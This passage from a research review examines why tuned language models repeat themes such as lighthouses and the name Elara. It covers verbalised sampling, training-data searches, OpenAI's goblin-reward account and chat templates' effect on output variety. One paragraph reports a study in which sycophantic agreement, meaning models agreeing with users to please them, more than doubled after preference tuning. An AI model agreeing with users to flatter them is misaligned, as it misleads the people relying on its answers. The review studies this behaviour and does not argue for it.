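| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 66% |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 59% |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 89% |

The headline gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times compares the third column of scores with the first. Most of that gain appears when the model is asked for an ordinary list, without probabilities. When the model writes the fourth story in a list, it can see the first three and avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate requests. Five separate requests for a joke about cars all produced the same pun about a fork in the road, while verbalised sampling produced five different jokes.

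For poems and stories, human raters saw a larger benefit from the probabilities. They rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Stories averaged 2.74 with separate requests, 2.76 with lists and 3.06 with probabilities. Poems averaged 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. For jokes, the list again provided nearly all the improvement, with averages of 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01.

The larger models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as their smaller counterparts and lost less quality. Lowering the probability threshold in the prompt increased diversity further, a control that users don't have when they ask for a plain list.

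### Asking for all the answers

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared verbalised sampling with a simpler request to list every possible answer. The questions had a fixed set of answers, such as the countries of North America, and the score measured how many of the valid answers appeared among 100 outputs. Asking for probabilities as well, as verbalised sampling does, raised the score in two of three comparisons and lowered it in the third.

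| Model and position of the instructions | All answers | All answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, user prompt | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o, user prompt | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, system prompt | 83.0% | 89.3% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar results on comparable questions, such as naming a US state. Separate requests covered 10% of the valid answers, lists covered 64% and verbalised sampling covered 67%. Both studies therefore suggest that, for short factual answers, the number of answers requested matters much more than the probabilities. Coverage is an easy test, though, because a model asked to list all the days of the week only has to know them, and the score ignores how often each one appears.

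Asking for a list of answers can also lower their quality. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers to each query in a set of real user queries, using a model chosen at random from 18 for each query. Requests for one answer at a time produced 13.7 distinct answers on average, while requests for all possible answers produced 27.8. But average quality, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 4.9 to 3.7, and it declined as the lists went on. On a separate set of questions, answers in lists were about a third as long as answers given alone. A list may therefore not help a user who wants one good story.

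### What recovery by prompting shows about the cause

If a tuned model writes varied stories after a change of prompt, training can't have erased its ability to write them. It must have changed what the model does by default. Many things could cause that change, including narrow SFT data and a reward that favours certain themes for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

Zhang and colleagues' own results show that verbalised sampling isn't specific to typicality bias. They tested it on poem writing at each training stage of Tulu 3 70B, an open model with published checkpoints. The base model's diversity score was 45.4. With direct requests, the score was 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With verbalised sampling, it was around 30 after each. The SFT model had not yet trained on preference pairs, so bias in those pairs could not have caused its loss of diversity, yet verbalised sampling still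 recovered some of that diversity.

Typicality bias in preference data can explain only part of the narrowing in these figures, because about 71% of the fall from the base model to the DPO model (24.6 of 34.6 points) had happened by the end of SFT, before DPO. Some of the fall during SFT may come from the removal of incoherent text. Typicality bias could explain the remaining 10 points, but so could any other reward advantage that DPO could amplify. Karouzos and colleagues found that the same post-training method led to different amounts of diversity in the Olmo 3 models depending on the training data, so a general human taste for the familiar can't be the whole explanation.

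The variety that a prompt recovers may also differ from the base model's variety. In the example with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, four independent answers from the base model would all be different only about 6% of the time, whereas a list of four different answers always includes all four possibilities. Listing can therefore make output more varied than the original distribution, even if training never narrowed that distribution. In the abstract of its ICML 2026 version, *Verbalized Sampling* attributes the gains to relieving "the pressure to produce a single 'typical' answer". This explanation applies equally well to a plain list.

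A direct test of the hypothesis would change the preference data instead of the prompt. Researchers could balance the pairs so that the chosen response is the more typical one only half the time, keep the quality gaps the same, and train a second model with the same method. If typicality bias causes much of the narrowing, the second model should return to the same few topics less often when given an ordinary request for one story. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting biased reward models to future work.

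## Tracing recurring themes to data and rewards

A preference for familiar text and a small reward advantage can explain how one theme displaces others, but not why that theme is so often a lighthouse. To explain that, researchers have to look for the theme itself in the training data and the rewards. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, searched Olmo 3's training data for words that recur in models' stories. OpenAI searched its rewards to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins.

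### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

Hamilton and Mimno gave five bare prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. Each model answered each prompt 1,000 times, which produced 20,000 stories and 12.8 million words. Another language model then extracted the characters' first names, their professions and the settings.

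The researchers kept words that at least two of the four models used and selected the 11 most common with a statistical test for breaks in the frequency ranking. These "core" words are the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of them appears in 88.3% of the stories. That figure overstates how alike the plots are, because a mayor can appear in almost any story about a town. But "lighthouse" appears in 51.2% of the stories and "keeper" in 48.1%, and 56% of Claude's stories have the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

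The four models' stories have lighthouses in common more than character names. "Lighthouse" was common in all four, from 1,328 uses per million words in GPT's stories to 9,012 in Claude's. Gemini used the name Elias about 12 times as often as GPT or Olmo, and Claude hardly used it. The name Mara came mostly from GPT, and Elara mostly from Olmo.

Hamilton and Mimno compared these rates with those in 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021, and in Olmo 3's pretraining and post-training data. They used a classifier to separate fiction from other text. On a balanced test set, a quarter of the texts it labelled as fiction were not fiction, so the counts of training stories are approximate. The table gives uses per million words.

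| Word | Novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in post-training data | Olmo's output | All four models' output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 | 1,221 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 | 1,495 |
| mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 272 | 198 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 | 3,005 |

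Amateur fiction doesn't explain the pattern either. Only 235 (0.09%) of 272,600 stories that people wrote for prompts on Reddit mention a lighthouse. Those prompts were specific, though, and the study has no stories from people who were told only to write a story.

### How much the post-training data can explain

The classifier found 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, and about 3.8% of them contain a core word. The share is 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data. Hamilton and Mimno report a total of 3,053 such stories, slightly more than the 3,010 that the three stages add up to. They conclude that a few examples had a disproportionate influence, and that models do not simply copy the dominant patterns in their data.

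Comparing 88.3% with 3.8% does not measure that influence fairly, because the first figure pools four models and the second comes from one model's data. Comparing Olmo's stories with its own post-training stories shrinks or reverses the gap for some words. Olmo uses "Mara" about 4 times as often as its post-training stories do, whereas the pooled output uses it 240 times as often. "Conductor" is rarer in Olmo's output than in its post-training stories. But Olmo still uses "Elara" 61 times as often as those stories do, and "lighthouse" 194 times as often.

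Even a gap of that size could come from copying. SFT teaches a model how often each topic appears in answers to each kind of prompt, and most of the training stories probably answered specific requests. Hamilton and Mimno fitted a topic model to the stories and found fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, as well as crude humour and adult content. Suppose that only 3,000 of the 78,958 stories answered bare requests such as "Write a story," and that 80% of those contained a core word. If 610 of the remaining stories also contained one, the overall share would still be 3.8%, yet a model that copied its data perfectly would use a core word in 80% of its answers to bare requests.

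Hamilton and Mimno did not break down their counts by prompt, although doing so would test this directly. They did find that lighthouse stories were most concentrated in clusters of generic fiction, as one would expect if many of the stories answered bare requests. They released the identifiers of the 3,053 documents, so someone else could run the test.

The share that rises across the three stages measures the training data rather than the model's own stories, so it does not by itself show that training progressively amplified the theme. The reinforcement-learning figure depends mostly on one source, a collection that, judging by its name, consists of instructions with several constraints. In that collection, 20.4% of 1,650 stories contain a core word. In a general collection for the same stage, only 1.9% of 1,751 stories do, which is below the SFT share. The combined counts from these two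 sources match the stage's totals almost exactly. A model in reinforcement learning also learns from answers it generates itself, so it did not necessarily learn to reproduce the stories in that dataset.

The DPO figure is hard to interpret for a different reason. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted response in each pair, but DPO trains the model on the difference between the accepted and rejected responses. If 8% of the rejected stories also contained a core word, the pairs would not consistently favor stories about lighthouses, but if only 2% did, they could favor them strongly.

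Even a difference in that direction would not mean that people preferred lighthouses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an Olmo 3 pipeline with 125,000 preference pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote every chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected response. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. Training on the Qwen pairs would therefore make a theme more common if the larger model used it more often than the smaller one, whether or not human raters would have liked it. The paper found this kind of side effect with sycophantic agreement, which means agreeing with users to please them. The rate of such agreement more than doubled after DPO, and it was higher after training on the Qwen pairs alone than on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

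The small share of core stories doesn't rule out preference tuning as the cause. If 1% of a model's stories were about lighthouses, raising that to 50% would multiply the odds by 99. At a β of 0.1, this requires a reward advantage of 0.46, which corresponds to raters choosing the lighthouse story 61% of the time. This calculation assumes that such an advantage exists, and Hamilton and Mimno did not measure any rewards. About 70% of the core stories they counted are in the SFT data, although their abstract might suggest that the theme is found mainly in preference data.

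*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* identifies stories in the training data that contain the right words, which makes those stories a plausible source of the pattern. The paper goes too far in calling this an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents, because the study did not include training a model without those stories. Doing so is feasible, because Olmo 3's data and checkpoints are public and the model is small.

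### Avoiding adult and copyrighted material

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that safety training could explain why models favour such rare stories. Olmo 3 seldom writes adult content, although its training data contain a good deal of it. If post-training teaches models to avoid adult content and copyrighted characters, the models might instead write the stories least likely to cause offence.

Avoidance alone would not produce the observed concentration. Removing some themes raises the shares of all the others by the same factor. If 90% of the training stories were off limits and none of those had a core word, the share with a core word would rise from 3.8% to 38%. Reaching 88% would require excluding about 96% of the stories. A rule against adult content also gives a model no reason to prefer a lighthouse to the many other harmless subjects, such as school trips, football matches and lost dogs.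 Some of the lighthouse stories in the data aren't even safe, because they appear among the fan fiction and toilet humour.

One detail does fit the conjecture. WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, has the largest share of core stories of any source Hamilton and Mimno list, at 22.8%. But that is 23 stories out of 101, less than 1% of the core stories in the data. With so few stories, the share in a larger sample could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 31%.

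The evidence that post-training makes stories milder is better. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue the openings of 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*. A classifier then assigned an emotion to each sentence.

| Author of the continuation | Conflict | Surprise or curiosity | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human author | 20% | 21% | 29% |
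| Base model | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| After all post-training | 7.5% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote much more conflict than people did, and the final model much less. Sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after SFT, so the model had not lost all emotion. Li and colleagues found changes in the same direction between base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. They also ran the experiment on two collections of less literary stories. Across the three collections, the share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity differed by up to 17.8 percentage points in the human texts, but by only 3.3 points in the final model's continuations.

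The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, though a model trained to avoid offence might well write less conflict. Li and colleagues point out that raters may prefer conventional stories, and that the SFT data may contain too much practical prose. The prompt could also explain part of the change from the base model to the SFT model, because only the tuned models received an instruction in a chat template. Each story's opening had already set its subject, so the results concern how a model tells a story more than which story it chooses.

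A direct test would be to post-train the same base model twice, with and without the safety examples and rewards, then count how often each theme appears in each version's answers to "Write a story." Neither team did this, so the conjecture remains untested.

### Goblins and a personality reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare first-hand account of a developer tracing a habit to a particular reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The words mostly appeared in metaphors. They became even more frequent with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that many appeared in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an option that added instructions to be playful and enthusiastic.

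Responses using the Nerdy personality were only 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. The personality's instructions could explain some of this, so OpenAI also examined the reinforcement learning behind it. OpenAI compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage a nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creatures higher. This percentage doesn't measure how much higher they scored, but even a small advantage can be enough for training to reinforce the mentions.

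The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to responses with them. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in both groups. Because creatures were much rarer without the instructions, that meant far fewer extra mentions there. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could then reinforce the habit. The model mentions goblins more often because of the reward, developers reuse some of its outputs as SFT examples, and the next round of training makes goblins more likely again. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

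Later events help separate the effects of the prompt from those of training. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. Removing the prompt presumably caused the drop, because OpenAI attributes it to the withdrawal and not to retraining. GPT-5.5 was never available with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, which the Nerdy instructions cannot explain.

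OpenAI's account of the goblins is stronger evidence of a cause than a search for words in training data, because OpenAI could see what the reward favoured. But it is a company's account of its own models, and it includes no comparison run in which only the reward was missing. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data together, so a later fall in goblins would not show which change mattered more. The case also concerns a figure of speech, which is a smaller part of a text than a story's subject. Still, a reward for a cosy or reflective tone could also accidentally favour lighthouses, and the preference could then spread to requests that don't mention tone.

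### How alike different models are

A reward at one company can explain a habit of that company's models, but the lighthouse appears in models from four developers, so explaining it calls for a cause they share. Before looking for one, it helps to know how much models resemble one another.

Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Models from different companies also gave similar answers. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a line of iPhone cases shared whole phrases, including "Elevate your iPhone with our".

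The lowest of these scores is close to the median that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers expressing different ideas. The comparison is rough because it covers a different set of models and only half the requests, but it leaves much less to explain than the raw scores alone would.

Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8. The count would be 1 if each model's answers formed a separate group, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if answers did not depend on the model. The models therefore overlap, but they are far from interchangeable. It is unclear what the count would be for 25 independent human writers.

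The best-known example, metaphors for time, also makes models look more alike than most topics do. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 11 other topics, including love, travel and food. On average, answers from the same model varied least when the topic was time. Across all models, time was the third least varied topic.

Models also differ in how they write. *Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) compared texts on subjects such as climate change and maths anxiety from a group of mostly 2024 models and a group of more recent ones. The two groups differed in style, which suggests that models of the same generation have something in common. Within the recent group, however, contractions ranged from about 1,200 to more than 30,000 per million words, so two models could favour the same image, such as a lighthouse, and still be easy to tell apart by their prose.

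### Favourite names

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* has the broadest evidence on repeated character names. It draws on 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German from 20 models, most of them written around five objects that the prompt supplied as pictures or words. By default, two characters drawn from one model's stories had a 7.3% chance of sharing a name, and the average model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its characters.

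In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most common in the birth records. In French, the only name in both top fives was Leo, which led both lists but accounted for 16.6% of characters and 0.7% of births. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the top five names in the stories in all four languages. The most common names also varied by language and model. For instance, Gemma 3 used Tiber most often in English, while Gemini Flash Lite used Elias most often in every language. Letting a model reason before it wrote did not help.

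The researchers then told each model not to use its 20 most frequent names. The chance of a shared name fell from 7.3% to 1.6%, but most of the remaining chance came from newly common names, such as Hemlock in Gemma's stories. Many of the replacements were invented, and the share of English characters with a name found in birth records fell from 52% to 20%. The researchers call this shift to new names a "balloon effect", because a squeezed balloon bulges elsewhere. Some of the effect is expected with any uneven distribution, because removing the top names increases the shares of the rest.

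When other researchers fine-tuned a version of Gemma to avoid overused names, it began to overuse different ones. Deleting the 3,053 core stories from Olmo 3's data might likewise replace lighthouses with another recurring theme, such as windmills. An experiment to test this would have to count every theme in the output, because a drop in lighthouses could look like success even if another theme had taken their place.

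In the most effective remedy, the model wrote its story with placeholders for names and then proposed five sets of names by verbalised sampling. This reduced the chance of a shared name to 0.8%. Adding software that kept a record of earlier stories and rejected overused names reduced it to 0.4%. Without that record, Elara remained the most common name throughout a run of 209 stories by one Qwen model. However, the method changed little besides the names. In stories written without the five objects, the plots remained similar.

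### Shared data or shared objectives

Models from different developers could return to the same themes because they learned from the same texts, or because their developers reward the same qualities. Learning from the same texts would spread particular names and phrases across models. If developers all reward gentle, easily understood stories, for example, their models would favour that type of story, but the details could still vary.

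The recurrence of the name Elara suggests that models learned it from shared texts. The name is almost absent from the novels and occurs about once per million words in the web fiction that Olmo 3 learned from, but 108 times per million in its post-training stories. It is hard to see how a general taste for gentle stories could lead several developers' models to the same rare name. Copying between models could easily do so. In Olmo 3's case, the copying went beyond SFT examples and preference pairs, since Ettinger and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to write reasoning examples for midtraining. These were mainly about mathematics and code, so they are unlikely to be the source of Elara, but they show that this kind of borrowing is ordinary.

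Copying can't explain how the name became common in the first model that used it. That model must have got it from its own training examples, from a reward, or by chance, if training amplified an early lead over other names.

The source of the lighthouse theme is less clear. Lighthouses recur in stories by different developers' models, although the characters' names vary by developer. The professions that appear alongside the lighthouses, such as clockmaker and fisherman, suggest the same quiet, old-fashioned world. This pattern could arise if the developers all rewarded that kind of story, or if their models learned from the same examples and each developer's later training then settled on a different name.

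Evidence about rewards could help to decide, but the existing evidence is indirect. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the scores from six reward models. The scores followed the human ratings less closely among answers that people rated about equally. They take this as a sign that reward models favour some answers over others that are just as good, which is the kind of arbitrary advantage that preference tuning amplifies. Some of the drop is unavoidable, though, because when human ratings barely differ, there is little variation for any score to follow.

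The analysis also compares each reward model with people, but shared objectives can explain the recurring themes only if reward models agree with one another about the same arbitrary choices. Researchers could test this by having reward models from several developers score pairs of equally good stories, one set in a lighthouse and one somewhere else. If most of the models scored the lighthouse stories higher, shared objectives would be a much more convincing explanation.

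## Chat templates and prompt wording

Training data and rewards can make a model favour a theme, but the text it reads before it answers also affects how varied its output is. Users write only part of that text, because the chat template surrounds each message and developers often add their own instructions. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) changed the prompt format while keeping each model the same, and found that the template usually made the answers less varied.

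### A request with and without its template

One of their requests was "Please write a news about a random topic." Llama 3 received it in four formats.

| Format | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Full template | A marker for the start of the text, a header naming the user, the request, a marker for the end of the turn, and a header naming the assistant |
| Fake template | A similar layout, with invented strings in place of the real markers |
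| Minimal dialogue | The word "user", the request and the word "assistant", all in ordinary text |
| Plain prompt | The request alone |

The full template ends with the assistant's header, so the model's next token begins its answer. A plain prompt doesn't mark where the request ends, so the model may either answer the request or continue it, for instance by adding a word limit.

Many templates also have a place for a system message, an instruction from the developer that comes before the user's message. The template Yun and colleagues used for Qwen 2.5 includes one describing the model as a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. Removing Qwen's template therefore removes an instruction as well as the markers.

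### How a template can become a learned cue

Developers typically introduce the template's markers during post-training, so a base model has not learned any particular response to them. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, every post-training stage relies on the template. For example, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes five stages, including SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO, that all train on conversations in the same format.

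The chat-tuning stages adjust what the model writes after the chat template's markers, and the loss doesn't measure what it would write without them. Some of the trained behaviour may carry over to plain prompts. If only part of it does, the rest appears only when the markers are present.

Suppose that, with its chat template, a fine-tuned model reproduces the topic shares of the earlier example, in which 60% of stories are set in a forest and the effective number of topics is 2.8. With a plain prompt, it follows those shares only 40% of the time and otherwise writes like its base model, which covers the four topics equally. The shares become 39%, 25%, 19% and 17%, and the effective number rises to 3.8. The template therefore does narrow the output, but the model learned this effect in post-training, because the template had no such effect before.

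Some of the best evidence for such a cue comes from tests of ability. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on the Tülu 3 instruction data in the usual chat format, then tested it with and without the chat template.

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned model, plain prompt | Fine-tuned model, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 26% | 24% | 39% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 18% | 16% | 31% |
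| Writing code (HumanEval) | 26% | 30% | 16% |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 9% | 9% | 3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 54% | 49% | 49% |

Without the template, the fine-tuned model scored close to the base model on the first four tests. The gains and losses from training therefore depended largely on the template. General knowledge was an exception. That score fell by five points with or without the template, so some effects of training carried over to plain prompts.

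The model can learn without the markers. A second copy, fine-tuned and tested with plain instructions, scored 44% in mathematics and 31% in following instructions. For these two tests, the important thing was that the prompt matched the training format.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tested the cue more directly. They gave the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 only the opening markers of its template, up to where the user's message would begin, and sampled a million continuations. They then searched the model's SFT data for the closest match to each one. Many continuations were nearly identical in meaning to a training example. One was a multiple-choice arithmetic problem that differed from the original mainly in its wrong answers. The markers alone can therefore elicit post-training material. But because the model was writing the user's side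 of the conversation, the experiment shows which requests it has learned to generate and doesn't test which topics it favours in its answers.

A cue can also be a single word. *Mid-Think* (2026) describes a way to make reasoning models think for a moderate time by inserting a trigger word. "Okay" works for Qwen3-8B, whose training examples of reasoning start with that word, but with "We" the model behaved almost as if its reasoning mode were off. "We" works for another model, whose examples start with "We need". These results concern the length of reasoning on mathematics problems, but they show how a model's response to a small piece of formatting can come from its training data.

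### Diversity with and without the template

In their main comparison, Yun and colleagues used five tuned models and nine tasks. In six of the tasks, the models answered questions, built sentences from given words, or wrote stories with a given opening. For each of these tasks, the models answered each of 512 prompts ten times, and the score was the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. In the other three tasks, the models wrote a news item, a travel recommendation or a book recommendation. The researchers collected 1,024 of these answers per model and format and used GPT-4o to extract one label from each, such as the topic or the title. All tasks used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9.

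The plain prompt produced the higher score in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On ROCStories, a set of short everyday stories, the average distance across the five models was 0.25 with the template and 0.43 without it. The table gives the scores for the three tasks closest to a free choice of topic, with the template first and the plain prompt second.

| Model | News | Travel | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
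| Llama 3 8B | 0.05, 0.14 | 1.31, 2.50 | 1.49, 4.03 |
| Tulu 3 8B (SFT only) | 0.17, 0.22 | 3.87, 3.73 | 4.45, 4.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12, 0.11 | 1.02, 3.37 | 4.30, 4.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.10, 0.15 | 2.51, 2.89 | 2.29, 3.15 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.07, 0.15 | 1.65, 3.23 | 2.61, 4.34 |

The template did not reduce variety in four cases, which were Tulu on travel recommendations, Qwen on news and on book recommendations, and Llama on the sentence-building task. These reversals are small, but the effect can vary greatly within one model. The template sharply reduced the variety of Qwen's travel recommendations and left the variety of its book recommendations about the same.

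Yun and colleagues define this score as the entropy of the labels divided by the logarithm of the number of different labels, so it cannot exceed 1, but every travel and book score is above 1. These scores are most likely ordinary entropies, without the division, which can reach 6.9 for 1,024 answers with natural logarithms. If so, Llama's book recommendations were as varied as 4.4 equally common titles with the template and 56 without it.

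The news scores are harder to interpret. Llama's plain-prompt score of 0.14 would mean only 1.2 effective topics if it is an ordinary entropy, or 1.4 if it is normalised over ten topics. Neither fits the paper's leading example, in which plain prompts produced news about sports, health and politics, while templated prompts produced mostly science. In a later test by the same researchers, a smaller Llama model scored 1.68 for news with a plain prompt, or about 5.4 topics. The news scores may rank the formats correctly, but they can't show how many topics the template removed. If the scores are normalised, even the ranking is doubtful, because the stated formula gives a score of 1 whether there are two equally common topics or fifty.

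The choice of model made at least as much difference as the format. Tulu, which had SFT but no preference tuning, gave the most varied outputs on all nine tasks in both formats. On seven tasks, its outputs with a template were more varied than any other model's without one.

Yun and colleagues compared all four formats on three models and three tasks. The plain prompt gave the most variety, and the minimal dialogue gave less. Replacing the real markers with invented strings increased variety only modestly. The models had never seen the invented strings, so if the template is a learned cue, the cue must include the general layout of a conversation.

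Another explanation is that the model sometimes responds to plain prompts with something other than an answer, which would raise the diversity score. The quality results don't rule this out. When a reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers to general questions, answers to templated prompts beat answers to plain prompts at every sample size.

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, reduced this problem by giving models the first 20 tokens of a human-written story to continue in both formats. They collected 50 stories for each of 53 writing prompts. The template further lowered diversity of meaning in all five tuned models tested. The only exception to the drop in diversity was on a measure of wording, in Llama 3.1 8B. This supports Yun and colleagues' finding, but the templated version also said "Write a story" where the plain version said "The story is as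 follows", so the prompt's wording changed along with the template. Each story also came with a premise and an opening, which left the models little freedom to choose a topic.

### Where in the answer the template acts

Yun and colleagues also measured next-token entropy over the first 50 tokens of answers to 128 requests. Entropy was lower with the template, and they report that the drop came early in the answer. They argue that the template restricts the model too early to a narrow range of answers.

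That would fit the evidence from Asvin G. and Lindsey that a tuned model's topic is predictable before it starts writing. But the entropy at the start of a response also reflects uncertainty about what kind of text comes next. After a plain request, the next words could be an answer, a second request or a comment on the first. The assistant's header rules out most of these, which would lower the entropy even if the range of topics stayed the same. Measuring entropy only where the model names its topic would avoid this ambiguity.

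Raising the temperature increased diversity in both formats, but less with the template. The difference would make sense if the template concentrates probability on a few tokens, because a moderate rise in temperature has little effect on a nearly certain choice.

### Fine-tuning one model with different formats

The Llama 3.2 models from the ability tests can also be used to test whether the fine-tuning format affects variety. The entropies for news, travel and books again exceed 1, so they are treated as ordinary entropies and converted to effective numbers of labels in the table. The story column is the average embedding distance over three story tasks.

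| Format in fine-tuning | Format in use | Stories | News | Travel | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.39 | 4.8 | 67 | 82 |
| Template | Plain | 0.49 | 10.5 | 35 | 39 |
| Plain | Plain | 0.44 | 9.3 | 111 | 51 |
| Template, with one-third unformatted text | Template | 0.41 | 7.3 | 80 | 48 |

The first two rows describe the same model. Removing its template made the stories and the news more varied, but it roughly halved the variety of travel and book recommendations. That drop conflicts with the conclusion that minimal formatting gives the most diverse output. A template can make output less varied in one task and more varied in another, depending on what the model learned for each. This model may have learned to recommend many different books from Tülu 3's data, although nobody has checked.

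The model in the third row never used a template, which helps to distinguish a learned cue from a direct effect of the format. It should be as varied as the second row if the template itself narrows output, and as narrow as the first if models learn to narrow their output in whatever format they are trained on. Its story score is about halfway between the two, closer to the first row on two of the three story tasks and closer to the second on the other. Yun and colleagues describe it as on par with the plain prompt, which overstates the match for stories. The result fits a partly learned effect, but it rests on one small model and apparently a single training run for each format.

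Yun and colleagues also tested prompts drawn from a pool of different chat templates. The stories were hardly more varied than with one template (0.39 in both cases). They conclude that the shared layout of conversations matters more than repeating one format. The variety of news and travel recommendations did rise, to about 7 and 111, so this conclusion applies mainly to stories.

### What models write without a template or a topic

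In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) removed both the chat template and the request. They wrote 36 short openings that name no subject, such as "Actually," and "I want to talk about something." Each of 16 models from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families generated 16,000 continuations of randomly chosen openings, or 256,000 samples in total. Another language model labelled each sample's subject.

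The models as a group wrote about a wide range of subjects, from archaeology to cooking. It took 123 categories to cover 98.6% of the samples, but the most common subjects differed between model families.

| Family | Notable subjects |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | Programming (27.1%) and mathematics (24.6%) |
| Llama | Literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%) |
| DeepSeek | Religion (4.6%, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS) |
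| Qwen | Multiple-choice exam questions |

Programming and mathematics together made up 51.7% of the GPT-OSS output, compared with 22.7% for Qwen and 19.9% for DeepSeek. Within these subjects, GPT-OSS mostly wrote about algorithms and number theory, while Llama and Qwen wrote basic Python and algebra.

The labels came from GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models under study, so Kwon and Zou had two other models relabel about an eighth of the samples. All three models agreed on the exact category only 63% of the time, but by each model's labels, more than half of GPT-OSS's samples fell under the two technical subjects. The pattern also held when Kwon and Zou split the openings randomly in half.

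The style of the opening mattered more. Mathematics and programming ranked highest after conversational phrases, bare punctuation and phrases such as "Let's break this down." Medicine and biology were more common after openings such as "This article presents". These openings name no subject, but they suggest a kind of document. Phrases like "Let's break this down" often introduce a worked solution, and phrases like "This article presents" often introduce a scientific abstract. The percentages therefore depend partly on the mix of openings, although every family received the same mix.

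Removing the template also produced some unusable text. In 6.8% of the samples, the model began to repeat a phrase over and over. The rate ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. Kwon and Zou cut off each sample where the repetition began.

With the standard template, the same openings often led to a clarifying question instead. Given "Let's think step by step", for example, a model might ask, "What would you like to think through step by step?" Kwon and Zou attribute this to post-training that teaches models to find out what users want, but they don't report how often it happened. These questions show that a template can change the kind of response as well as its range of topics. A study that counted topics would have to decide how to handle responses without a topic.

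They also repeated the request for a metaphor about time with 14 models, collecting 50 answers from each in both formats. With the template, the answers again clustered around rivers and weavers. Without it, they included mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows, and were more spread out on a two-dimensional map of their embeddings. It is unclear how far the share of river metaphors fell, because the comparison includes no count of the metaphors, and Schaeffer and colleagues showed for the templated answers that a cluster on such a map need not correspond to one image.

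### What family differences reveal about training data

The contrast between families suggests that training data matter. All the models received the same openings, so the openings can't explain why one family wrote code and another wrote fiction. Models of different sizes from one developer also tended to cover similar subjects. The two GPT-OSS models had a similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical shares of each subject. Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen's exam questions reflect extensive use of exam data in training.

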